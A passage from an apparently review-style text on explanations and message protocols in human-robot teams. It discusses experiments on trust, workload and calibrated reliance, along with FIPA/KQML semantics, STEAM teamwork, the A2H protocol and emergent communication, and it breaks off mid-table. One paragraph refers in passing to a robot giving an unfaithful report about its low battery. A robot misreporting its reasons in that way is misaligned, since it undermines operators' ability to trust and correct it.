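Expertise in logic is also different from expertise in rescue. Hurley and colleagues think that people who know the task would be more useful participants, and that people whose work involves finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might do better than logicians. A rescue service could test its operators cheaply by planting faults in G1's rules during training and counting how many the operators find.

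## Do explanations make human–robot teams work better?

Explanations may not help a team find casualties sooner, even if the operator understands G1's rules well enough to find every fault a trainer plants in them. The operator has to read the explanations while doing other work, and may make the same decisions without them. Researchers test whether explanations help by having people do a task with a robot, usually a simulated one, with and without explanations. The results can look contradictory, partly because the researchers measure different outcomes.

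### Four outcomes that people confuse

- Task performance: how well or how fast the team does the job, such as the number of casualties it finds in an hour.
- Workload: how much effort the job takes. Most of these studies use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, frustration and similar burdens.
- Stated trust: how far people report that they trust the robot.
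- Calibrated reliance: relying on the robot where it is right and overruling it where it is wrong.

Researchers sometimes count how often people rely on a robot without checking whether they should have. Suppose G1 gives a recommendation about each of 20 rooms, and is right about 14 and wrong about 6. The table compares an operator who gets no explanations with one who gets merely persuasive explanations and one who gets explanations that expose G1's mistakes:

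| Explanations | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Persuasive | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Informative | 13 of 14 | 1 of 6 | 14 | 18 |

Persuasive explanations raise acceptance from 14 to 20 without adding any correct decisions. Informative explanations add four correct decisions but don't change total acceptance, so a researcher who counted only acceptance would conclude that they had no effect. To measure calibrated reliance, researchers need a robot that is sometimes wrong, and they have to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

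### Building a house in Minecraft

Some of the clearest evidence that explanations can slow people down comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had 30 people build a house of 89 parts with a simulated robot that could gather and craft materials but not build. Each person built the house three times with the robot. They believed they were meeting three different robots, but the program was always the same and only the explanation changed:

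- No explanation.
- A short status phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood".
- The decision tree that chose the robot's action, with four leaves and the active branch highlighted.

The team had already tested understanding by showing 48 people recordings of the game and questioning them. Both formats helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree made them significantly better at predicting what it would do. If better understanding led directly to better teamwork, teams given the tree should have built fastest.

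The 13 less skilled players finished significantly sooner with the status phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. The 17 more skilled players took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display showed the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as how it chose its own actions.

Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions. But the skilled players lost time, so the similar ratings do not show that reading an explanation has no drawback. Participants reported more trust with the tree than with no explanation, at least when the display left out the robot's guess about them. They also rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent. An engineer choosing by ratings would therefore pick the tree, even though neither group built fastest with it.

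Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved as skilled players expected, so the explanations distracted them without telling them much. This is plausible because the team had tuned the robot to cooperate and everyone could see its view of the game. The researchers divided players into novices and experts only after noticing two clusters in how fast people built the house alone, so the contrast needs confirming with new participants. The "experts" were skilled at Minecraft but had no special knowledge of the robot. An experienced rescue operator might also gain little from constant explanations of G1's ordinary behaviour, but could still need a reason when G1 skips a room.

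### Seeing a partner's rules and changing them

If people can see a robot's rules but cannot change them, the only thing they can adjust is their own behaviour. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested whether letting people edit the rules would help more. They used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup for a shared score. Fifty people played four rounds in each of two kitchens, in five groups of ten:

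| Group | What controlled the partner | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Decision tree | The player could view and change the tree |
| Retrain | Decision tree | A program retrained the partner for five minutes, then showed the player the tree |
| View | Decision tree | The player could view the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden tree | The same tree as in the "view" group | The player saw nothing |
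| Hidden network | Neural network | The player saw nothing |

The partner was identical in "view" and "hidden tree", so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanation. Seeing the tree gave no measurable advantage in score, but with ten people per group, only a large advantage would have been likely to show up. The trees had also shrunk to two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, so players could probably learn the partner's habits just by playing.

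Editing the tree did help in one kitchen. Players there could work separately, but they earned more for soups that mixed ingredients, which were easier to make if they passed things to each other. People who could edit the tree outscored those with the fixed tree, and their scores improved over the four rounds. In the other kitchen, a barrier forced players to pass everything across, and no group improved significantly.

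The neural network beat all four tree groups in the kitchen with the barrier. In the other kitchen, it beat every tree group except the one that could edit. This doesn't show that hiding a partner's reasoning helps teamwork, because the network had already outscored the tree with simulated partners, averaging 403 points to 315 in one kitchen and 295 to 171 in the other. An engineer choosing between a readable controller and a stronger unreadable one faces the same trade-off. Editing recovered much of the difference in only one of the two kitchens.

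Ratings mostly followed the score. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, players trusted the network more than the hidden tree, although they could not see how either one worked. But in Minecraft, trust rose with an explanation that did not speed up the work. A trust rating alone is therefore not enough to tell whether people are responding to how well a robot performs or how well it explains itself.

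Editing also didn't suit everyone. People who already knew about decision trees improved more, and ratings of the editing screen ranged from under 35 to over 75 out of 100. Players had unlimited time to edit between rounds. A rescue operator could similarly edit G1's rules between missions, perhaps to let it finish a nearby room before recharging, but would have little time to edit them during a mission.

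### Announcing the next step

Explanations might take less time if the robot spoke them aloud. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) compared spoken and written messages in Overcooked. The robot partner first chose a subtask and then carried it out, so it could announce its choice, for example "I want to put onion in pot". In pilot tests, constant messages overwhelmed people. The final version sent messages only when they mattered for coordination, such as when the player stood in the partner's way, and at least six seconds apart.

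Of 38 participants, 14 got no messages, 14 got text and 10 got speech. Average scores were 125 without messages and 114 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Workload did not differ significantly. Participants who got speech improved fastest over the four 80-second sessions. They gained 11 points per session, compared with 8 for text and 5 for no messages, but these differences could also be due to chance. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that the study was too small to detect effects of the size they observed.

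Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later sessions, so the study partly tested whether people noticed them. The partner also sometimes changed its subtask halfway through, which made its last message wrong. The messages gave the partner's immediate goal but not its reason for choosing it, so they are closer to Minecraft's status phrases than to an answer to "why?".

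### Choosing plans for several vehicles

Explanations look more useful when the person's main job is to judge a recommendation. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-UxV Management*, had participants direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan and a second choice. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and at every level the agent was wrong in three of them because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted.

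Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. The agent's first plan was right in only five of the eight missions, so someone who always accepted it would have been wrong in the other three. Better performance is therefore a fairly good sign that greater transparency made people better at judging when to rely on the agent.

Explanations were probably especially valuable because the agent's errors came from missing information that the operator had. Suppose a neighbour tells the rescue operator that a family lives on the second floor, and the planner recommends searching the ground floor first. If the planner lists the facts behind its recommendation, the operator can see that the neighbour's report is missing and overrule the planner. The list would help much less if the planner had the right facts but a faulty detector, because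 the operator would have nothing to check the detector against.

Other studies found less consistent benefits. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five studies of this kind for Australia's defence science agency, including Mercado and colleagues'. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance and had no apparent effect on workload or response time, but in some studies further information made performance worse.

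The findings on trust conflict. Bhaskara reports that in a study by Mercado and colleagues, trust rose only when the agent also gave its uncertainty. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, showing the agent's reasoning raised trust, but adding its uncertainty did not raise it further. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied a robot that accompanies soldiers and found that trust rose in only one of their transparency groups. Designers therefore can't assume that showing a confidence percentage beside each recommendation will make operators trust it more, and they shouldn't always want it to, since a low percentage ought to reduce trust.

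### Searching for victims with a talking robot

Mercado and colleagues' agent was an adviser. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen and colleagues (2022) studied a robot that did half the work. Each of 72 participants searched a simulated disaster area with a program called RescueBot, which had one of four communication styles:

- Silent: it only asked for help when it needed some.
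- Transparent: it reported what it knew, did and decided.
- Explainable: it added reasons to these reports.
- Adaptive: it gave each reason once and then dropped it, and sent only crucial messages when less than five minutes remained.

Everyone did two versions of the task. In one, the person and RescueBot each had their own victims to rescue. In the other, they shared a list, and RescueBot needed help to carry critically injured adults and to tell boys from girls. The researchers paused the task twice to ask questions such as where RescueBot was and which areas it had searched. The table gives average workload out of 100 and the share of these questions that people answered correctly:

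| Style | Workload, separate work | Workload, shared work | Correct answers, separate work | Correct answers, shared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 39 | 45 | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 35 | 39 | 42% | 59% |
| Explainable | 30 | 37 | 47% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 34 | 37 | 44% | 69% |

When the work was separate, all three versions that sent messages did better than the silent version. When it was shared, only the explainable version did significantly better than the silent one. The two columns of correct answers are not directly comparable because some of the questions differed. Workload did not differ significantly between styles, and the averages do not suggest that reading messages was a burden.

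Verhagen and colleagues found no significant effect of style on team performance, which combined speed, completeness and rescuing victims in the right order. People who knew more about what RescueBot was doing did tend to perform better, especially when the work was shared. But this is a correlation, and people who are good at the task may have more attention to spare for the robot.

Stated trust was lowest with the silent robot and about equal for the other three, so giving reasons did not raise stated trust above the level reached with plain reports. However, people relied more on the explainable and adaptive versions than on the silent one, and more on the adaptive version than on the transparent one.

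"Reliance" here meant the share of victims that the participant found first but RescueBot rescued. It measured how much work people left to RescueBot, not whether they were right to do so. RescueBot also asked for help when it could not identify a child, instead of guessing wrongly, so participants had little false information to reject. In a later paper, *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues note that empirical research on how interdependence affects trust calibration is lacking and describe an 80-person experiment on the question.

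Wright, Lakhmani and Chen had 32 people carry out a simulated military search with a robot that addressed them in either a directive or a nondirective style. Task load, or how busy people were, affected performance more than the robot's style did, although style had some effect on response time and workload.

### Preferring a robot without working better with it

Some well-known studies measure trust or preference more than results. Edmonds and colleagues (2019) showed people a robot opening medicine bottles with safety caps. Displays showing the robot's steps as symbols and the forces on its hand raised trust more than a text summary did. Participants watched the robot but did not work with it, so the experiment did not test whether they would rely on it at the right moments. The results do suggest that text is not always the best format. If G1 gets stuck in a door frame, a picture of where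 its bumper is pressing may be more convincing than a report that the door is narrow.

In 2021, Siu and colleagues studied people playing the card game Hanabi, in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on each other's hints. People scored about equally well with a rule-based partner and a learned one, but clearly preferred the rule-based partner. This shows that a partner can be much easier to like and understand without the team scoring any higher. It is not evidence for explanations, because neither partner gave any.

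Yuan and colleagues (2022) used explanations for another purpose, to help robots learn from a person. In their game, scout robots explore dangerous ground for a human commander. The robots propose plans, explain them, and learn from the commander's reactions how much weight to give competing priorities, so disagreement is useful information. If the operator rejects G1's plan to recharge after reading that the robot ranks battery charge above unsearched rooms, G1 could change the ranking. Acceptance rates would be a misleading measure of success here, because an early rejection may improve later proposals.

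### The cost of reading

Explanations can harm a team by taking time and attention from the job. The best evidence for this is that skilled players in Minecraft were slower when they received explanations. The harm would probably be greater for someone supervising several robots.

One reply is that engineers can keep explanations short. In the Minecraft study, novices gained from a phrase of two or three words but not from a tree with four leaves. The adaptive version of RescueBot left out reasons it had already given. People relied on it and knew about its actions roughly as much as they did when it always gave reasons. But even a short message interrupts people, and they may stop noticing messages that rarely matter.

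Another reply is that people may lose time at first while they learn how a robot works, but gain it back later. The faster improvement with spoken messages in Overcooked would fit this, but the evidence is weak, and the sessions added up to little more than five minutes of play. A rescue operator might work with the same robot for years. That favours explaining G1's rules in training, when nobody is waiting to be rescued, and limiting messages during missions to exceptions.

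Another reply is that the robots in many experiments do little that needs explaining. A cooperative robot that fetches wood, or a robot cook that follows two rules, seldom surprises anyone. Explanations might have helped more if the robots had behaved strangely for good reasons. This criticism is fair, but it supports explanations only for surprising behaviour.

### Accepting wrong advice

The other main harm is that an explanation can make people accept a recommendation they should have rejected. Researchers call it "complacency" when people fail to check what an automated system does. An operator who is given a reason may assume that the robot's decision accounts for everything relevant, and so stop checking.

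Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, examined how complacency depends on how much information people have. Reasoning that included ambiguous information encouraged complacency. When people had more information about their surroundings, they rejected more of the agent's recommendations, whatever reasoning it displayed. This is an improvement only if the rejected recommendations were wrong, but it suggests that people need something to check the robot against. For G1, this might be the camera image shown beside "no casualty is in view".

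Luebbers and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of guidance in augmented reality, which overlays graphics on a person's view. Prescriptive guidance shows where to go, while descriptive guidance shows information for deciding, such as how likely each area is to contain the target. An operator shown an arrow to the east wing can only obey or ignore it, but one shown a map of the probabilities can notice that the robot still gives a high probability to a room that someone has already searched. The map takes longer to read, though, so reducing the risk of following bad advice can slow the operator down.

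In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) studied decision-tree explanations from a learning robot in a virtual reconnaissance team and reported that the explanations had a positive effect. Reconnaissance is a good setting for studying reliance because the person must act on the robot's report about danger before finding out whether it was right. Researchers can separately count how often the person accepts a false all-clear and how often they take needless precautions.

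Defenders of persuasive explanations can reply that people also overrule robots when they shouldn't. If a robot is nearly always right, getting people to accept more of its advice could help even if the explanations don't expose any errors. Suppose G1 makes 100 recommendations and 95 are right. Without explanations, the operator rejects 19 of the right ones and accepts 2 of the 5 wrong ones, making 21 mistakes. With persuasive explanations, the operator accepts everything and makes only 5 mistakes.

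This argument depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Persuasion here prevents 19 needless rejections but adds 3 accepted errors, so it does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about six times (19 / 3) as harmful as rejecting a right one. If a needless rejection means searching an empty room again, and an accepted error means leaving a casualty behind, the error is far more than six times as harmful. For a robot that sorts parcels, persuasion might be harmless.

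### Professional operators and physical robots

None of the team experiments described so far had professional rescuers working beside a moving robot. Most participants were young adults at a screen, and many came from universities. If they trusted the robot too much, they risked only a low score, so they had much less reason to check its advice than a rescue operator has.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, asked 34 professional nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that keeps ships from colliding or running aground. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting but not mental workload. The results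 from students also showed no effect on workload, which is some evidence that the finding is not limited to beginners. But interpreting a system's information is different from working alongside a robot for a whole shift.

Studying calibrated reliance with professionals is difficult because good robots make few mistakes. Suppose operators accept 50 percent of wrong recommendations without explanations and 25 percent with them. A researcher would need about 55 wrong recommendations in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, even if every decision were independent. Collecting that many would take about 550 recommendations per condition if the robot were wrong one time in ten, or about 150 if it were wrong three times in eight, like the agent in Mercado and colleagues' study.

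Researchers therefore have good reason to use unreliable robots, but people who see a robot fail three times in eight missions soon learn to check it. An operator whose robot has been right 200 times in a row is more likely to stop checking. A rescue service could study this by planting a few sensor faults in months of routine drills, turning explanations on for half of the drills, and recording how long each search takes and which bad recommendations the operators accept.

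## How do designed message formats help people and robots work together?

When G1 sends "Room 12 clear", the operator may cross the room off the list. But G1 may send this message after its camera finds no human shape from the doorway, while G2, from another manufacturer, sends it only after scanning behind the furniture. An explanation could resolve the ambiguity later if the operator thought to ask for one.

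A communication protocol settles such matters in advance. It needs a vocabulary that everyone knows, a stated meaning for each message, and rules for who must send what and when. The rescue team might agree that "clear" means a robot has scanned the whole room from inside, and that a robot that moves on without doing this must send "not searched". G1 would then have reported the skipped room without being asked, maintaining its common ground with the operator. Designers can write such definitions because they choose the messages, which they don't do when robots learn their own.

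### Requests, agreements and failures

In the 1990s, researchers designed general languages for messages between software agents. The best known are KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and its successor FIPA-ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both draw on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a way of acting. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football match, where a referee who says "foul" changes the state of the match but a player who says it does not. Messages therefore have both content and a type, which shows what the sender is doing.

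The library that FIPA (2002) published has 22 message types. One of its sample exchanges is about delivering a box. Adapted to the rescue, it might look like this:

| Field | Operator's message | G2's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Request | Agree |
| Content | G2 delivers the jack to the stairwell | G2 delivers the jack to the stairwell, with low priority |
| Reference | Order 567 | In reply to order 567 |

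From the reply, the operator learns that G2 intends to do the job, but not straight away. A format can also include rules about which messages may follow which. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, wrote such rules for KQML as a formal grammar. The only message type that every FIPA agent must support is "not understood", which lets the sender know that the original message had no effect.

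A "failure" message has a place for a reason, so G2 could report that it did not fetch the jack and give the locked storeroom as the reason. However, FIPA acknowledges that its formal definition does not express that the reason caused the failure. If the storeroom was locked but G2 had turned back earlier because the corridor was dark, the same message would still fit the definition, though it would be as unfaithful as G1's report about its low battery.

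A message's stated meaning can also differ from what people expect. An operator who sends "cancel" probably wants G2 to stop. In FIPA's language, "cancel" means only that the sender no longer intends G2 to do the job, and stopping G2 takes a separate request. A "cancel" button on the operator's screen should therefore send both messages.

### Private beliefs and public commitments

FIPA defines an "inform" message by the sender's state of mind. The sender believes the statement, wants the receiver to believe it, and does not think the receiver already knows whether it is true. Labrou and Finin likewise defined KQML's messages by the agents' "cognitive states".

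In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objects that such definitions do not suit systems of independently built agents, because nobody can determine those agents' beliefs and intentions in a uniform way. If G2 runs on a neural network, it is uncertain what would count as G2 believing that a room is clear. Its manufacturer could claim that every message complied with the standard, and the rescue service could not disprove it.

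*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) makes the same criticism of KQML and FIPA, but limits it, because definitions can refer to the beliefs and intentions of an agent written in AgentSpeak, where these are explicit. An engineer with access to G1's program could check whether G1 believed the room was clear when it sent the message. This does not help with a robot whose manufacturer keeps the code secret.

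Singh instead proposes defining messages by the public commitments they create. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) describes a commitment as an obligation that one agent, the debtor, owes to another, the creditor. When G2 agrees to deliver the jack, it becomes the debtor and the operator becomes the creditor. Anyone who can read the messages and see the stairwell can check whether G2 kept its promise. Similarly, a report of "clear" could commit G1 to having scanned the room from inside, which the operator can check against G1's recorded positions.

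Commitments are better for coordination than for explanation. An operator can use them to show that G2 broke its promise, although this is hard if the promise had no deadline. To find out why G2 broke it, the operator also needs the beliefs and goals that led G2 to do something else. A designer can define the messages with commitments and log the beliefs separately.

In the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) adds that broad standard message types are rarely adequate, so developers add further meanings without documenting them. He recommends types made for the application. "Room scanned from inside" would tell a rescue operator more than a general "inform" message, although operators would have to learn every new type.

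### The duty to tell the team

Suppose G1 is clearing rubble from the stairwell so that it and G2 can reach a casualty. The drone broadcasts that the casualty has walked out through another exit. G2 receives the broadcast and could drive off to its next job. If G1 missed the broadcast, it would go on clearing rubble for nothing.

Under Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's joint intention theory, G2 has a duty to prevent this. They distinguish a convoy, in which drivers share a goal, from ordinary traffic, in which drivers only coordinate. Team members are jointly committed to a goal when they all believe it is not yet achieved, all want to achieve it, and know this about each other. A member who privately discovers that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless may stop pursuing it, but must then try to let the whole team know.

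*Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes STEAM, a working program based on the theory. Tambe built it after teams of simulated helicopter pilots kept failing in military exercises. In one exercise, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the others at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. The developers had written a separate rule for each situation they foresaw, but new failures kept appearing.

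With STEAM, the commander must make sure the others know the engagement is over. The company also treats scouting as a joint task that fails if the scout cannot do its part, in which case the company goes home instead of waiting. In benchmark runs, the pilots avoided almost all the earlier failures. Tambe reused all 283 of STEAM's rules for a team of transport helicopters and wrote no new coordination rules. In simulated football he could use only 38 percent of them, because the players often failed to recognise a teammate's mistake, such as a failed pass.

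This is good evidence that a general duty to inform can replace many special rules, although the developer ran the tests and the team members were all programs. A duty to inform also does not guarantee that everyone finds out. When radio messages can get lost, a robot has to wait for a reply and resend the message if none comes, and even then it can be hard to be sure that every member knows.

### When a message is worth sending

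The theory does not specify exactly when to communicate. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) contrasts two ways of filling this gap. Nicholas Jennings had agents announce that they had achieved a shared goal as soon as they believed it. STEAM first weighs the cost of the message against the expected cost of miscoordination. An agent speaks if:

chance that a teammate does not know × loss if it does not know > cost of the message

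Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that G1 missed the drone's broadcast. If it did, it will waste 10 minutes on the rubble. Thick walls block the radio, so G2 would have to drive back for 1 minute to tell it. The expected loss from silence is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, which is longer than the drive, so G2 should go back. It should stay silent if the chance that G1 missed the broadcast is below 10 percent, or if the drive would take more than 2 minutes.

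Tambe's pilots behaved this way. In good visibility, they did not announce each waypoint on their route, since the others had probably seen it and missing it would have mattered little. They did announce enemy tanks, even though the others had probably seen those too, because a pilot who had not would be in danger.

G2 may also be unsure whether the goal has really become pointless, perhaps because the broadcast was faint. A false alarm would make G1 stop useful work, which Tambe calls a nuisance cost. G2 should then speak only if:

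chance that the news is true × chance that a teammate does not know × loss > cost of the message + chance that the news is false × nuisance cost

If G2 is 80 percent sure and a false alarm would waste 4 minutes, the left side is 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 minutes and the right side is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 minutes, so G2 should not tell G1 to stop. STEAM also allows a weaker message, a warning that the goal may be under threat. This message wastes no time if it is wrong, but it does less good.

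The rule lets G2 explain why it stayed silent as well as why it sent a message. If the operator asks why G2 did not message G1, G2 can report the chances and costs it used, and the operator can correct a bad estimate.

The minutes in this example are more precise than the values in STEAM, which were only low, medium or high, with costs supplied by people. STEAM also assumed that teammates in the same place could see the same things, which is reasonable for identical helicopters but wrong for an operator outside the building. The cost of a message to the operator should also include the interruption.

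### Plays as commands and explanations

Robots have less to tell each other if they already share a plan. A "play", a term borrowed from team sports, is a named team plan that the operator and the robots both know. One for the rescue team might be:

- Name: sweep the floor.
- Start: the operator calls it, and at least one room is unsearched.
- Roles: G1 searches the rooms in order, G2 waits at the stairwell to relay radio messages, and the drone watches the windows.
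- End: G1 has searched every room, or one of the robots cannot do its part.

The operator calls a plan with one phrase, which gives all three robots their jobs. The robots can later use the same plan to answer questions. If the operator asks why G2 is standing still, G2 can reply that it is relaying messages for the sweep. Nobody has to work out this reason from G2's behaviour, because G2 is following the plan that the operator called.

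STEAM's "team operators" work much like this. Each is a shared plan with conditions for starting and ending, and one of them covers both the scouts and the helicopters waiting for them. But the software pilots selected these plans themselves. Tambe's tests show that software agents can carry out shared plans, but not whether people find plays easy to call or understand.

A play explains a robot's role, but not every choice within it. "I am sweeping the floor" does not explain why G1 skipped a room. The explanation can also become outdated if the robots swap roles. In STEAM, when a team loses an essential member, another member or subteam can take over the role if it is capable and not essential elsewhere. The replacement must then announce the change. If the drone took over from G2 as the relay, the operator would need the same announcement, or would still expect to find G2 at the stairwell.

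### Sharing goals or sharing beliefs

Robots can tell their teammates what they are trying to do or what they believe about the surroundings. Tambe's model gives priority to goals. For example, one teammate needs to know whether another still intends to fetch a jack, but not which route it will take. Teammates should also share a belief when someone's next step depends on it. Scouts, for instance, report the enemy's coordinates as well as the fact that they have finished, because the others need the coordinates to choose their positions.

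Tambe lists nine failures from the original exercises. Only one came from withholding a fact about the surroundings: a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, so the team planned a needless detour. Most of the rest involved members who had dropped out, started too early or never received a role. Tambe picked these failures as illustrations, so they only weakly suggest that sharing information about goals and roles prevents more failures than sharing facts about the surroundings.

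For people, the value of goal and belief messages probably depends on the task. "I am returning to base" is enough for an operator who wants to reassign the room, but one who suspects a broken gauge needs to know what G1 believes about its battery. Kopecka and colleagues' participants preferred explanations with both a goal and a belief, but they only rated the explanations and did not use them in a task. The studies by Fernandes and Sardinha and by Mercado and colleagues gave people a task but did not compare goal messages with belief messages.

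### Speech and lights on a hospital cart

Even a well-defined message can fail if people miss it or have no time to work it out. Two studies from 2025 compared speech and lights on a robotic crash cart, which holds supplies for medical emergencies and helps staff find them. In both, a hidden person operated the robot.

In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) took the cart to a training event at a medical school. In each of twelve 15-minute sessions, nine or ten participants tried to resuscitate a mannequin of a one-year-old boy while actors playing relatives cried and interrupted. Depending on the session, the cart named the right drawer aloud, blinked a light on it, or was an ordinary cart.

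Participants reported less effort with speech than with lights or the ordinary cart. The evidence for a broader reduction in workload is weak, because a test of all six workload scales together was not significant (p = 0.086). Only 45 of the 115 participants completed the workload questionnaire, and those in the same session went through the same emergency, so their answers were not independent. The researchers did not test whether anyone found supplies faster.

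Some participants asked for items that were not in the cart, and the robot had no message to tell them so. Tanjim and colleagues think this may have contributed to frustration, which was slightly but not significantly higher with the robot. One of the hidden operators suggested adding a button for "That item is not in this crash cart". In FIPA's terms, the robot could inform people but could not refuse a request or report a failure.

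The other study, *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025), took place in a laboratory. In pilot tests, people could not tell from the alert sounds what they were supposed to do, and they started searching the drawers before the robot had finished saying "Kindly open drawer 1". The researchers shortened the phrase to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers.

In the main experiment, 84 people in teams of three or four tried each arrangement:

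| Finding supplies | Medication reminders | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Lights | Lowest |
| Lights | Speech | Middle |
| No help | No help | Highest |

The differences were significant on all six workload scales. But both versions of the robot used speech and lights, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the benefit came from speaking the drawer number, silent reminders or the combination. The results of both studies favour speech for finding things, probably because a person can hear "Drawer 1" without looking at the cart. This is a reason to consider speech for urgent messages to the rescue operator, who is watching several robots on a screen.

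### Protocols for today's software agents

Language models have revived interest in agent communication. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to each other. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 such protocols and found that most handle delivery and format increasingly well but offer much less support for asking what a message means, keeping a shared context, or checking that an action fits what the sender intended.

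Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A protocol can deliver the message correctly formatted, but it has no built-in way for the receiving agent to ask which Springfield is meant. Developers have to handle this in prompts or extra code, which may differ between systems. KQML and FIPA-ACL, by contrast, defined meanings in detail, but they relied on vocabularies that experts built by hand, which made both languages too rigid for many uses.

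People are usually outside these protocols altogether. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, propose an agent-to-human protocol that gives each person a "Human Card" listing their role, skills, availability and contact details. An agent looks for a suitable person when its confidence in its next action is too low, when the action is irreversible, or when it is stuck. It then sends one of four types of message:

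| Type | Expected reply | The agent meanwhile | Example from G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Allow or deny | Stops | "May I enter the stairwell? I may not be able to get out." |
| Clarification | One of several options | Pauses the task | "Do you mean room 12 in the east wing or the west wing?" |
| Solicitation | Missing information | Waits for it | "What is the door code?" |
| Notification | None needed | Continues | "Room 12 clear." |

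This would suit a busy operator in some ways, because the message type shows at once whether G1 is waiting, and pressing a button is quicker than typing an answer. But the only demonstration is a simulated software repair, in which an agent asks an engineer which of two files to change and then whether it may restart a service. Liang and colleagues compare the protocol with an ordinary chat-based agent, but they report no measurements and did no user study.

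The conditions for contacting a person also have gaps. A robot that is confident but wrong about a room asks for help only if the action is irreversible or the robot gets stuck. The card can show that the operator is available, but unlike STEAM, the protocol does not weigh the interruption against the expected loss.

A2H also does not define what the words in a message mean. "Room 12 clear" is a valid notification whether G1 scanned the room from inside or only viewed it briefly through the door. All four message types go from the agent to the person, so an operator cannot use any of them to ask what "clear" means.

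## Can messages that robots learn for themselves be made readable?

With a designed protocol, someone decides before the mission what "clear" means. Robots can also develop their own messages during training, which researchers call emergent communication. Nobody writes down what these messages mean, so an operator monitoring G1 and G2 might see only "0.82, −1.37" and not know whether it was about a casualty or a staircase.

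### How a private code develops

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, engineers train several agents together. Suppose G1 can see a casualty that G2 cannot, and both earn a reward when G2 reaches the casualty. G1's neural network turns its camera image into two numbers, and G2's network receives these along with its own observations. The numbers are arbitrary at first, but G2's choice depends partly on them, so the training program can calculate how a small change in them would have affected the reward, and adjust both networks. After many attempts, G1 sends different numbers for different places, and G2 drives to the right place.

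The reward depends only on whether G2 arrives, so training does not push the numbers towards anything a person would recognise. Two training runs can also produce different codes. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) mixed agents from separate runs of the same method. Teams with emergent codes did clearly worse, although mismatched coordination habits may have contributed.

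The code can also refer to things people would not think to mention. In one common game, a speaker describes a picture and a listener must pick it out from several. The speaker can succeed by describing the background colour. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attempt to prevent this by showing the speaker one dog and asking the listener to find a different dog. The match between the agents' symbols and human categories rose only slightly, to 45 percent.

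Engineers have three main remedies. They can restrict the form of the messages, tie them to human language during training, or decode them afterwards.

### Fewer symbols and fewer messages

People use a limited set of words, so one restriction is to give robots a limited set of symbols. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* with prototypes, a small set of number vectors that the agents learn in training. Every message must be one of these vectors. The usual alternative is a one-hot code, in which each symbol is a row of zeros with a single 1. One-hot symbols are all equally far apart, but the distance between prototypes varies, so it can carry meaning.

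They also limited how often agents could send messages. Each agent has a gate that controls whether it sends a message at each step, and a budget sets the share of steps on which it should send one. In the first stage of training, the agents send a message at every step. In the second, they learn to operate the gate and earn a reward for keeping it open. In the third, they lose reward when they stray from the budget.

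Karten and colleagues tested this on a simulated road junction. Up to ten cars cross without seeing each other, so they must communicate to avoid collisions. These are the results for the medium-difficulty version:

| Messages | Successful runs | Failures per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
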